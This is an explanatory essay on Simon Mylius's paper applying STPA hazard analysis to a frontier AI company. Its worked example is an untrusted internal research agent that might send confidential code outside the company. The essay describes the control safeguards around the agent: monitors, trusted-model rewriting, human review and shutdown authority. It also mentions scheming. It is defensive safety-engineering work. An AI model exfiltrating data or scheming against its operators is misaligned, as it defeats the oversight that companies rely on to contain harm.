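# Simon Mylius's "Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA"

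## What the paper proposes and the ideas it rests on

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm before anything has gone wrong. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from older safety-critical industries to a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first developed the method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for aerospace. The analyst maps which people and components direct which others in a system, then searches the map for instructions that could cause harm. Mylius tries the method on a single case, in which an AI agent that a company uses internally might send the company's sensitive code to outsiders.

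Mylius, the sole author, submitted the 29-page paper to the preprint server arXiv on 2 June 2025. He wrote it during a Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and had already presented the same example in a short talk, *STPA & AI Control*, dated 27 March 2025. He is a chartered engineer, and in his Future of Life Institute profile, *Simon Mylius*, he reports 13 years of integrating safety-critical systems in hydrogen and high-voltage vehicles. He has since led MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reported AI incidents by type of risk and severity.

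Two people who helped with the paper also contributed to the work it builds on. Benjamin Hilton, who supervised the project, co-wrote the safety case from which Mylius took his scenario. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) John Thomas, who commented on the paper, co-wrote the STPA handbook. Their involvement is a good reason to think Mylius applied the method correctly, but it is not an independent test of whether the method works.

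### The gap in companies' safety frameworks

By early 2025 many AI companies had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model would count as dangerous and what the company would then do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March and compared them on nine elements. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other elements included conditions for halting deployment, the timing of tests, and oversight. Companies derive their thresholds from threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. None of the nine elements covers how a company should find its threat models.

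Drawing on METR's survey and on Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson's *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Mylius reports that companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Experts may well produce a good list of hazards, but he argues that nobody can easily check whether the list is complete, and that interactions between systems, or the effects of how a company is organised, are easy to overlook. His evidence is what companies had published, which may be less than what they did, so he writes that they "do not describe in detail any structured approach" to hazards.

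Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had made a similar criticism in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which lists the lack of systematic risk identification, of a defined risk tolerance and of quantitative assessment among the critical deficiencies of company frameworks. They agree with Mylius that AI companies should borrow from other industries, but they recommend different methods. They propose catalogues of known risks, open-ended red-teaming (in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for) and the kind of modelling that nuclear engineers use, which combines event trees, which run forward from an initiating event, with fault trees, which run backward from a failure. STPA's developers consider event trees and fault trees inadequate for complex, software-heavy systems.

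In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks and objected that a list of imagined scenarios will always be incomplete. They asked companies to estimate the total risk, including the part that nobody has thought of. STPA makes the search for scenarios more orderly, but it does not meet this demand because it does not estimate the risk from scenarios the search misses.

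Mylius writes that STPA can identify causal factors that "may be missed" by unstructured hazard analysis, such as workshops and internal discussions. He does not claim that it is better than other systematic methods, which he says may produce similar results. He proposes that STPA complement companies' existing capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, or be used to check what they cover. He expects two further benefits. Each finding links back to the harm it could cause, so a team can see what to revise when the system changes. Language models could also do part of the work, because it breaks down into small, well-defined tasks.

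Mylius supports his main claim with one worked example. He compares its results with the published safety case for the same scenario, which was only a sketch, rather than with the output of a workshop on the same system.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The case for STPA starts from a disagreement about what causes accidents. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018), in the handbook that Mylius cites for the method, describe the traditional approach as decomposition, which means dividing the system into parts, studying each part separately, and then combining the results. This works well for some properties. For example, you can find the weight of a complicated object by weighing its pieces and adding up their weights.

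Failure mode and effects analysis, an established technique, applies the same idea to safety. An analyst lists the components, considers how each could fail and traces the effects. Fault trees and event trees link failures into chains. In the handbook's example of a bursting tank, moisture causes corrosion, which weakens the metal, and the metal then ruptures under pressure. An engineer can put a barrier at each link of such a chain and estimate how likely each failure is.

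All this assumes that components behave in the system as they do alone, that each operates independently, and that there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions between them. Calculating probabilities also requires assuming that failures follow a statistical pattern, which Leveson and Thomas say is untrue of software and people. They accept that the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the electromechanical machines of earlier decades, but object to relying on them for systems in which software and people interact in ways that can't be seen by examining any one part.

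One of their examples involves car ferries on the coast of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled all of the company's cars on board. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices had worked as intended, and nothing was wrong with the cars or the ferries. An analyst going through the car component by component would have considered how the anti-theft device might fail, but would have had little reason to look for problems it could cause while working correctly.

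Leveson and Thomas's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats accidents as failures to keep a system within its safety constraints, and safety as a property of the whole system. If every airline chose its own routes and landing times, too many aircraft might converge on Heathrow at five in the afternoon, even if every aircraft worked perfectly and every pilot was competent. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. A broken component can also cause a system to violate a constraint, so STAMP still covers the failures that the older methods look for. STAMP is a model of how accidents happen, and STPA is the procedure for using that model to find possible causes in advance.

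### The vocabulary of STPA, on one control loop

The procedure has four stages. The analyst decides which outcomes to prevent, maps the system, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each could come about. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the stages with an airliner's automatic brakes. The crew arms a brake unit, which should apply the brakes automatically after landing. The unit depends on sensors that measure wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. The unit, wheels and sensors form a control loop in which the unit sends commands to the wheels and the sensors send information back.

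| Term | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable | Injury to people, or damage to the aircraft |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions | The aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground |
| Safety constraint | A condition the system must meet to prevent a hazard, usually the hazard stated in reverse | The aircraft must keep a safe distance from objects on the ground |
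| Controller | A person, team, program or AI agent that directs some process | The brake unit, and above it the crew |
| Control action | A command or directive from a controller to the process it directs | "Brake" |
| Feedback | Information about a process that returns to its controller | Wheel speed, weight on the wheels |
| Control structure | The map of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback | Crew at the top, brake unit below, wheels at the bottom, with arrows in both directions |
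| Process model | What a controller believes about the process it directs | "The aircraft has landed" |
| Unsafe control action | A control action that leads to a hazard in some context because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration | The armed unit does not brake while the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing |
| Loss scenario | An account of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action | During anti-skid braking the wheel-speed signal drops to zero for a moment, the unit registers the aircraft as stationary, and it does not brake |
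| Causal factor | One contributing cause within a loss scenario | The false belief that the aircraft has stopped |

Under "worst-case outside conditions," a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from the nearest town, because its operators can prevent the release but can't control the wind. Leveson and Thomas apply the same rule to safeguards. An analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even if a backup exists, since the backup may not work when needed.

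In this vocabulary, the brake unit's "belief" is a stored value, which often reflects an assumption its designers made. A person's belief is what they take to be true, and missing feedback can mislead people just as badly. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. The nose of a real aircraft dips slightly when the aircraft stops. The simulator's software left this out, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals or more training would have treated only the symptom. According to the handbook, the best solution was to program the missing movement.

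The description of an unsafe control action should state the true situation, and the controller's beliefs belong in the loss scenario. For example, an analyst should write "The unit brakes during a normal takeoff" rather than "The unit brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", because the second version names one cause and so makes the others easy to overlook. Following the handbook, analysts also look in the fourth stage for cases where the controller issues the right command but the system does not carry it out, perhaps because of a wiring error.

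Leveson and Thomas say that their four categories of unsafe control action (missing, wrong, mistimed, or of the wrong duration) are provably complete. This is a large part of what makes the method systematic, but it applies only to the categories. An analyst can still leave a controller out of the control structure diagram, or fail to think of the context in which a command becomes dangerous.

In STPA, to "control" a process is to direct or constrain it. Leveson and Thomas count interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance and workplace culture as forms of control, and a control action can be as ordinary as a manager setting priorities. Air traffic controllers control pilots in this sense, even though pilots may disregard an instruction when safety requires it, and the analyst's job includes asking what happens when a command is not followed. Mylius acknowledged in his talk that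 the word was overloaded, since "AI control" is also the name of a field of research on preventing harm from AI systems that may be working against their operators.

This breadth is much of the method's appeal for an AI company. Mylius argues that one control structure can include staff, teams, software and AI agents, and that the analyst need not assume that anything has failed, because harm can also come from processes that run as designed. It is less obvious that the method suits cases where someone intends the harm. Mylius avoids the word "accident" so as to cover deliberate misuse as well, and the handbook deals with security by adding a single question at the fourth stage, where the analyst asks how an adversary could have caused the flaw or tampered with the command or feedback. That adversary is typically an outsider who interferes with the control loop, whereas the possible adversary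 in Mylius's scenario is the AI agent itself, which the company has placed inside the control structure and given work to do.

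## The four stages, worked through on the paper's example

In the example, an AI company gives its research staff an AI agent that can plan and run experiments. The work involves confidential code, some of which contains the company's algorithmic insights. The agent can read and change files in the company's code repository and browse the web, and nobody knows how trustworthy it is. Mylius supposes that it might try to send code outside the company, and looks for ways the company's safeguards against this could fail.

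### Stage 1: deciding what to prevent

The analyst first draws a boundary around the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the system's designers have some control over. Mylius includes the whole company, both staff and software, and excludes the public internet. A tighter boundary around the agent and its monitoring software would have shortened the analysis, but it would also have excluded the commercial pressures that explain the late shutdown at stage 4.

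Mylius next lists six losses: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the company's capacity to operate. He works through only the loss of intellectual property. In the handbook's procedure, the analyst names the stakeholders, asks what each of them values, and turns each answer into a loss. All six losses fall on a single stakeholder, the company, though Mylius notes that a full analysis might add other losses, such as harm to national security.

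Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a similar coding agent and also listed six losses from the developer's side. One is the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, which has no close counterpart on Mylius's list and could happen without any code leaving the company. They left out society's losses because, they argued, society is a higher-level stakeholder and mixing the two levels would blur the boundary. Either choice is defensible if the analyst records what it excludes, because in the later stages the analyst looks only for ways the listed losses could happen.

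Mylius then takes 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumes the company already has, and prints four of them. The hazards in this example therefore come from the threat model, not from STPA. He follows one hazard, that the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities, and links it to four losses: intellectual property, reputation, money and legal compliance.

In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, and this list has eighteen. They also say that a hazard should describe a state of the whole system and should not name a component, but this one names the agent. As worded, it would not cover a leak caused by an employee pasting the agent's work into an outside service. "Confidential code leaves the company without authorisation" would cover it. Mylius had limited his analysis to leaks by the agent, so the wording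 does little harm here, but a company that copied it into a broader analysis would leave such leaks uncovered. Carlucci and colleagues listed only eight hazards, and several of them describe the whole system, for example that the safeguards do not match the capabilities of the deployed model.

The analyst gets a safety constraint by reversing the hazard: the agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities. Mylius stops there, but Leveson and Thomas add a second form for cases where the hazard occurs anyway. Here it might be "If sensitive data leaves the company, the company must detect the transfer and limit the damage." Carlucci and colleagues write three constraints for each hazard, covering prevention, detection and recovery, for a total of 24. The extra work seems worthwhile here, since a prohibition alone doesn't indicate how quickly anyone must notice a leak or react to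 it. But a constraint should leave the means open. Writing "the company must install a filter on outgoing traffic" would mean choosing a solution before finding out what goes wrong.

### Stage 2: mapping who directs whom

The control structure starts from a list of roles. A developer gives the agent its tasks, and a layer of software passes tasks and results between the agent and the checks on it. Automated monitors rate how suspicious each result looks. A less capable but more trusted model can rewrite doubtful results, and an automated code review screens the agent's requests to the file store. A human reviewer inspects the results that the software refers and decides whether they break company policy. A safety team, which Mylius calls the blue team, maintains these safeguards and can shut the deployment down. Scheduled evaluations test whether the monitors and the human reviewer are still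 reliable. Mylius draws the structure as two diagrams, one of the company and a more detailed one of the agent's working environment.

The agent sits in the middle of the map, with arrows entering and leaving it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process. Here the developer directs the agent, and the agent issues its own commands when it requests files or runs an experiment. The analyst therefore has to include the agent's commands in stage 3 along with the other controllers' commands.

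Leveson and Thomas give an order for filling in the arrows. The analyst assigns each controller its responsibilities, then asks which commands it needs to carry them out, what information it needs to use those commands well, and where that information will come from. For example, the safety team has to stop the deployment in an emergency, so it needs a shutdown command. To use the command well, the team must know when an attempt is under way and, afterwards, whether the deployment really stopped. So it needs alerts from the monitors and the reviewer, and confirmation from the deployment itself. If the diagram shows a shutdown arrow going down and no such information coming back, the analyst has found a flaw before stage 3.

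Vague labels such as "command" or "status" can hide a gap of this kind because they don't show whether the right information is flowing. Confusing a control action with feedback matters less because, according to the handbook, the analyst will usually encounter the same problem again at stage 4.

Mylius leaves out the work done before deployment, when the safety team designed the safeguards and a red team (staff who play the attacker) tested them. His analysis can therefore account for a flaw in those tests only indirectly, as someone's misplaced confidence in a safeguard. He also leaves out protections that a real company would probably have, such as software to prevent data loss and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. A company analysing its own deployment would have to include them in its analysis.

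Mylius also seems to have left research leadership off his list of roles by accident, since at stage 4 he describes research leaders who resist a shutdown. As long as the leaders are missing from the map, nobody will ask how their own control actions, such as setting deadlines or overruling the safety team, might be unsafe. STPA allows analysts to revisit earlier stages, so an analyst who finds an unlisted person at stage 4 should go back, add them, and work forward again.

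How much detail to include is a matter of judgement. Carlucci and colleagues reduced a comparable company to three controllers (a safety and security office, a software engineer and the agent) with seven control actions. They write that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. They think the method makes such judgements open to audit but cannot remove them.

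### Stage 3: asking four questions of every command

The analyst now checks each control action against the four categories of unsafe control action, with one question for each. For the safety team's power to shut the deployment down, Mylius gives these answers:

| Question | Unsafe control action | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|
| What if the command never comes? | The team does not shut down the deployment when a leak occurs | Secrecy |
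| What if it comes when it should not? | The team shuts down the deployment when no leak has occurred | Productivity |
| What if the timing is wrong? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak | Secrecy |
| What if it lasts too long? | The team keeps the deployment shut after it has investigated and taken the required action | Productivity |

A needless or overlong shutdown exposes no code but wastes research time, which is a different loss from the one Mylius set out to follow. Mylius recommends prioritising at stage 3, so an analyst with limited time can set such answers aside here. They should stay on file, though, because a needless shutdown could contribute to a late one in the future. Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios include a false alarm that damages trust between controllers and makes people less willing to issue or obey a justified order later.

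Each unsafe control action should link back to at least one hazard. Mylius links the late shutdown to 12 of his 18 hazards. According to Leveson and Thomas, an unsafe control action that matches no hazard suggests that the analyst missed a hazard at stage 1. The needless shutdown may be an example, since none of the four hazards that Mylius prints leads to lost productivity. But he gives hazard links only for the unsafe control actions he takes on to stage 4.

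In the handbook, the question about duration applies only to commands that continue over time, such as steady pressure on a brake. If "shut down" is a single order, like flipping a switch, it has no duration, and the overlong shutdown is a "restart" order that comes too late. Both descriptions capture the problem, but the second works only if the control structure includes a restart command. Without one, an analyst who marks the duration question "not applicable" will miss the problem.

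Leveson and Thomas also expect every entry to name the controller, the command, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. Some entries in Mylius's table don't fit this form. For the agent's request for files, the entry under wrong timing describes the code review responding too slowly, which involves a different controller and command and needs its own row. "Delays the shutdown" is also too vague because it sets no time limit. The handbook's examples leave a blank for the number of seconds, which somebody must fill in before anyone can test whether the system complies. The entry can then be reversed, as a hazard is, to give a constraint on the controller: the safety team must shut down the deployment within so many minutes of an attempt.

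The control actions that Mylius prints are numbered as high as 24. At four questions each, a full pass means at least 96 questions, and each can have several answers or none. He prints the results for four control actions and takes one unsafe control action from each to stage 4, chosen to show a range of causes rather than for their importance. Carlucci and colleagues asked 28 questions about seven control actions and recorded 22 unsafe control actions.

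### Stage 4: explaining how it could happen

The analyst now asks what could cause each unsafe control action. Mylius offers one loss scenario for the late shutdown. The safety team detects an attempt to send code out but delays shutting down the deployment because the company is under pressure to finish important research. Mylius lists four causal factors. The company's goals of rapid research and security conflict. The team mistakenly believes it can safely let the task finish under closer monitoring. Security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist. The people making the decision underestimate the damage from a leak compared with the harm from a delay. As a result, the agent keeps running and the code gets out. This happens without any equipment failing, since the team knew about the attempt and had a command that would have stopped it.

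According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this stage is to list causal factors without working out how they combine. Mylius places his four factors within a scenario, but they fit two different versions of it. The safety team may have been able to stop the deployment but talked itself out of doing so, or the research leaders may have overruled it when it wanted to stop. Better information about the risk would help a team that is too confident in its monitoring, but would do little for a team that has been overruled. Writing out both versions in full would make this difference clear.

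It is also hard to know when the list of scenarios is long enough. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, offers a check by sorting loss scenarios into four classes:

- The controller has adequate information and still makes a poor decision.
- The controller's information is missing, late or wrong.
- The controller gives the right command, but it does not reach the process properly.
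- The command arrives, but the process does not respond as it should.

Mylius's scenario belongs to the class of poor decisions. The other classes suggest further explanations for the late shutdown, such as an alert that sits unread overnight, an order that goes to an engineer who is off duty, or a deployment that takes hours to stop. Carlucci and colleagues examined a very similar case, in which the safety office orders a halt only after the agent has produced harmful output. Their explanations include a slow internal decision procedure and a late warning. They add that an engineer who is slow to stop the agent may know the safe course but face adverse personal or organisational consequences for taking it, which is close to Mylius's conflict of goals. Thomas notes that the answers may have to come from experts on the system, in which case the analyst's job is to ask them the right questions.

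Mylius says that the causal factors should lead to safety requirements, but does not write any. The following is an illustration and does not come from his paper:

> When a monitor or reviewer reports a suspected transfer of confidential code, the safety team member on duty must suspend the deployment within 15 minutes. Research managers may not delay or reverse the suspension. Only an executive with no responsibility for research deadlines may authorise a restart.

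This gives the safety team the authority it lacked and takes the decision away from people with a deadline to meet. It also prevents the team from deciding during an incident that closer monitoring is enough. The 15 minutes is a placeholder, and a real limit would depend on how fast code could leave the company. The drawback is that the team will suspend the deployment more often when nothing is wrong. The rule also adds a controller and a command to the map, so the analyst has to return to stage 2 and then ask the four questions about the restart, which would be unsafe before the investigation finished.

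The second scenario Mylius works out is more technical. The software layer orders a reset between the agent's tasks, but a bug stops the reset from completing, and the software carries on as if it had. Mylius's causal factors are the bug, inadequate testing, the false assumption that the reset worked, and the lack of any check that it did. An ordinary search for component failures could well have found the bug. The missing check matters more, because without one the company would not notice if the reset failed for another reason. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its earlier command succeeded and has no feedback to correct it. A suitable requirement might be that the agent receives no new task until a separate check confirms the reset.

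Mylius lists this problem at stage 3 under "command not provided", although the software did send the command. Under the handbook's rules, it belongs only at stage 4, among the commands that are sent but not carried out. He found the cause anyway, but an analyst who relied on stage 3 to catch such cases would probably miss others. His other two scenarios concern the reliability of human review and the limits on the agent's access to files. In both, the designers had relied on a false assumption.

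Stage 4 can easily produce more scenarios than analysts can use. With a language model's help, Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios from their 22 unsafe control actions, found them too detailed to work with, and grouped them into roughly 30 general types. Thomas instead recommends that analysts write a few broad scenarios, look for a design change that would address each, and add detail only where they find none. For the late shutdown, a rule that keeps research managers out of the decision would cover many variants, regardless of which project was behind schedule or who was pressing for more time.

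## Using the results in a safety case and running a trial

A company with a rule that keeps research managers out of the shutdown decision still has to show that the deployment is safe enough to continue, and a safety case is one way to do that. In 2024 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their plans for highly capable models. Anthropic planned an "affirmative case", and Google DeepMind planned a safety case validated by a red team. In an appendix, Mylius sets out a pattern for building a safety case from STPA results.

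### From a finding to a claim of safety

The pattern and the published safety case for the same scenario both use the claims, arguments and evidence format. Whoever writes the safety case starts with a broad claim, argues that it holds if certain narrower claims hold, and repeats this for each narrower claim until evidence can support it directly. Mylius describes the levels for a generic threat model but does not fill them in for his own example. The table fills them in for the late shutdown, with illustrative wording and evidence.

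| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| System | The company can safely use the agent for internal research, with its present access to code and the web |
| Loss | The deployment does not lead to an unauthorised loss of intellectual property |
| Hazard | The agent does not transmit sensitive data to external entities |
| Control action | The safety team can shut down the deployment in time to stop a transfer |
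| Unsafe control action | The safety team does not delay a shutdown after an attempted leak |
| Loss scenario | Pressure to finish research does not delay a shutdown |
| Evidence | The staff member on duty has written authority to suspend the deployment, and did so within 15 minutes in every drill |

The drills support the claim that research pressure does not delay a shutdown. That claim covers only one loss scenario, so the claim above it also needs evidence about the others, such as an alert that nobody reads overnight. The hazard claim, further up, needs a branch for each safeguard against a leak, and the shutdown is one of several.

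The quality of the evidence matters as much as the structure. A written policy shows only that the company has adopted the rule. An unannounced drill in the week of a research deadline would be much more convincing, because it would test the rule under the conditions in which it fails in the scenario.

Mylius writes that the pattern can build confidence that the safety case has missed no causal factors. That confidence depends on each list in the chain being complete. The handbook's four categories cover the unsafe control actions, but the lists of losses, hazards and loss scenarios depend on the analysts' judgement. For example, Mylius's losses all fall on the company, so a safety case built on them could show only that the deployment was safe for the company.

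The pattern also has no obvious place for a correct command that the system fails to carry out, like the reset that never completed, because it puts every loss scenario under an unsafe control action. An author who follows the pattern should add a separate branch for such cases.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

Suppose the company replaces the agent with a model that works several times faster. The losses and hazards stay the same, but the 15-minute time limit may be too long because the new agent could do more damage in that time. The company has to set a new limit, repeat the drills and recheck the claims that relied on them. If no person could react quickly enough, the company might add an automatic shutdown, and the analysts would then have to return to stage 2.

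An incident can also undermine the safety case. If a research manager talks the safety team out of a suspension, the claim about research pressure is false, and the claims that depend on it are unsupported until the company fixes the problem. The links from STPA show which parts of the safety case need revising, as long as someone keeps the links up to date.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, doubt that safety cases for frontier AI currently work this way. In established industries, they write, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because its developer found no problems in testing. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already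 made. They recommend tools such as a hazard log, which records each hazard and can be linked to the actions meant to reduce it. Their criticism also applies to Mylius's example, since he leaves out the design and testing of the safeguards. But this omission comes from the scope he chose, and analysts can apply STPA before a design exists.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will make high-assurance safety cases, which justify great confidence that no significant risk remains. According to Mylius, Greenblatt argues that companies will struggle to achieve enough security and to deal with scheming, in which a model appears to cooperate while pursuing goals of its own. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt also thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Mylius replies that a company that deploys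 without a high-assurance safety case can still use the loss scenarios in its risk assessments. This is probably the more realistic use, and the late shutdown is worth fixing even if nobody writes a safety case.

### Links to other company processes

Mylius lists 14 governance processes that could use the results of STPA and 14 that could supply information to it, with a large overlap. He describes each link in about a sentence and recommends that others work through the links in detail. The late shutdown helps to explain four of the links.

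Model evaluations could test the assumptions behind a safeguard, such as the safety team's belief that it can safely let a task finish under closer monitoring. Whether this is safe depends on what the agent can do and what the monitors can catch, and the company can measure both. The team could then use the results to confirm or correct its process model.

An analyst can also use STPA to propose capability thresholds. A manual shutdown works only if a person can react before the agent does serious damage. The company could set a threshold at the point where a person can no longer react in time, and require an automatic shutdown mechanism for any model beyond it. This threshold would be based on when a particular safeguard stops working, whereas companies' existing thresholds are usually based on a type of harm.

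For emergency procedures, the finding shows that the company must settle in advance who decides, how fast, and who may not interfere. Mylius suggests that companies also share loss scenarios with government bodies, which could use them to plan their responses and run exercises.

After an incident, investigators can reuse the control structure in Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a sister method to STPA in which they ask why the existing controls did not prevent the loss. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, December 2024), Google's engineers describe a 2021 outage caused by a program that reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to be using too little of it. The program received a false usage figure for a critical service and scheduled a large cut. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody had set it up to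 notify anyone. An investigator who stopped at the false figure would have missed the absent notification, which made the delay useless as a safeguard.

### A seven-step trial

Mylius recommends that companies without a structured method try STPA on a narrow problem first. His procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose one threat model and assign one or two people to analyse its hazards.
2. Give them time to learn the method. Mylius expects this to take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety.
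3. Have them interview the people who know the system and its deployment in depth, and draw the control structure from what they learn.
4. Have them list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
5. Review and prioritise the results, and compare them with the risks that the company's current techniques have identified.
6. Assess the impact of anything new, develop mitigations, and repeat the analysis to see whether they work.
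7. Add up the cost and weigh it against the new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses they could cause.

The comparison in step 5 is only fair if the company writes down its existing list of risks before the trial begins. Otherwise people may decide afterwards that they already knew about a scenario, or count an old worry as a discovery. The team should also log everyone's hours, including those of the people it interviews, and record which findings led to a change in the system, since new scenarios are of little use if the company acts on none of them.

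Two further precautions would make the result easier to trust. Reviewers should rate the severity of each scenario without knowing whether it came from STPA. A second team should also spend the same number of hours on the same system using the company's usual approach, because any team that spends several more weeks studying a system will probably find something new. This roughly doubles the work, but without it the company can't tell whether the findings came from STPA or from the extra time.

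### Bureaucracy, cost and expertise

Mylius anticipates the objection that STPA involves too much process for companies that work quickly. He replies that analysts can concentrate on the losses that matter most. He also cites the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, to support keeping the work focused on action. But setting priorities reduces only some of the work, because analysts must draw a detailed control structure first.

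His main evidence on cost is a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Elsewhere he quotes the same passage as "4 other major incidents", which implies at least one more. The figures come from a 2021 report by Tim Falzone of Google and the handbook's co-author John Thomas, so they are not an outside assessment. The incidents had also already happened, and it is easier to match a defect to a known incident than to recognise its importance beforehand.

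Falzone also co-wrote the 2024 USENIX article, which does not repeat these figures. It gives the effort per analysis as "engineer-weeks" and reports hundreds of scenarios across some of Google's most complex systems, but not how many would have caused an outage.

In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes an analysis of a planned system for adding road closures to Google Maps. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total finding and fixing seven design flaws. In one, the software would have compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences to the map. If an update failed, the next comparison would have shown no difference, and the closure would never have appeared. The designers had assumed that an earlier command had succeeded, as in Mylius's example of the reset. The flaws were easy to correct because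 the system existed only as a design document.

*STPA for Program Management* (2025), a talk about a programme that curates training in generative AI, describes a similarly modest effort. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took roughly 50 hours in total. They considered the result accurate but not exhaustive.

These cases show that a small amount of STPA can be worthwhile, but they don't show how much work a complete analysis takes. Klein's group covered only about 20% of its control structure, and Klein says that Google rarely finishes an STPA, usually because the first fifth already reveals so many problems. Snover, a colleague, adds that MIT's version of the method requires engineers to deal with every loss scenario, and that Google has departed from it because that standard doesn't suit commercial software. Google's approach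 is a sensible way to improve a design, but it isn't enough for a safety case built on Mylius's pattern, because the top claim depends on all the branches, including those in the other 80%. A company should therefore decide before a trial whether it wants a list of improvements or support for a claim of safety, and should not use the work needed for the first to estimate the work needed for the second.

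Mylius also argues that early analysis saves money because the cost of fixing defects rises exponentially during development. He refers to a considerable body of evidence but cites one article, from 2010. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, make a similar case using a chart of data from a 2018 study, which they call a coarse characterisation. For the road-closure system, they compare 26 hours of engineering time with the months they estimate would have been needed if the flaws had reached production. But the flaws never reached production, and a single estimate can't show that costs rise exponentially.

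Mylius's argument that spending on prevention should be in proportion to the possible harm supports early analysis better here than the argument that changes cost more later. Changing who may order a shutdown probably costs about the same before deployment as after it, but no later repair can undo a leak that happens in the meantime.

Mylius is more optimistic about expertise than Google's experience justifies. He points out that people can learn STPA from courses and that companies can hire experts. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes several years of trying to spread the method there. The instructors found that two days were too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure, and that choosing the right level of abstraction was especially hard. They later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half of those who registered for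 the first one came, and most people who attended the workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus recommends using examples from the company's own software and guidance from an experienced analyst. Most engineers at an AI company resemble Google's trainees more than the system-safety specialist Mylius has in mind, so the budget for a trial should include a mentor.

### Using language models for part of the work

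STPA divides the analysis into small tasks, and language models might do some of them if experts are scarce. Mylius adds that the method records how each result follows from the last, so a person can check them. He accepts that other systematic methods have the same advantage.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried a modified version of STPA on an app that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well behind the best available, to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and checked its work at the important steps. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards into 50, at a level of detail the researchers chose. The researchers say they would not have thought of many of these without the systematic analysis, such as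 the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. They designed safeguards for three of the 50.

The numbers measure how much the model produced and are weak evidence of its quality. Some of the hazards break the handbook's rules. For example, one hazard is that the system lacks a central dashboard, but this describes a missing solution, and a hazard should describe a dangerous state. An analyst who accepted it would add a dashboard without asking what could go wrong or who would look at it. Hong and colleagues later noticed that nothing in their design ensured that anyone checked the dashboard regularly. They conclude that developers remain crucial for judging relevance and importance. Carlucci and colleagues also had to condense the loss scenarios that a model had helped them write.

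In both cases, the model made candidates easy to produce but left people with a lot of sorting. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. Mylius expects reasoning models to become more reliable at this kind of work, but he also cites Graydon and Lehman's 2025 advice to treat AI-written safety arguments as experimental until research shows they are valid.

Unlike a hiking app, the agent in Mylius's scenario may be working against the company, so the company should not let that agent, or another copy of the same model, decide which loss scenarios to discard. It could have a different model propose scenarios and have people choose which ones to drop. People will also have to supply much of the information. A model can suggest that research leaders might resist a shutdown, but somebody has to ask the staff whether the safety team could overrule them.

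## Whether the method finds causes of harm that others miss

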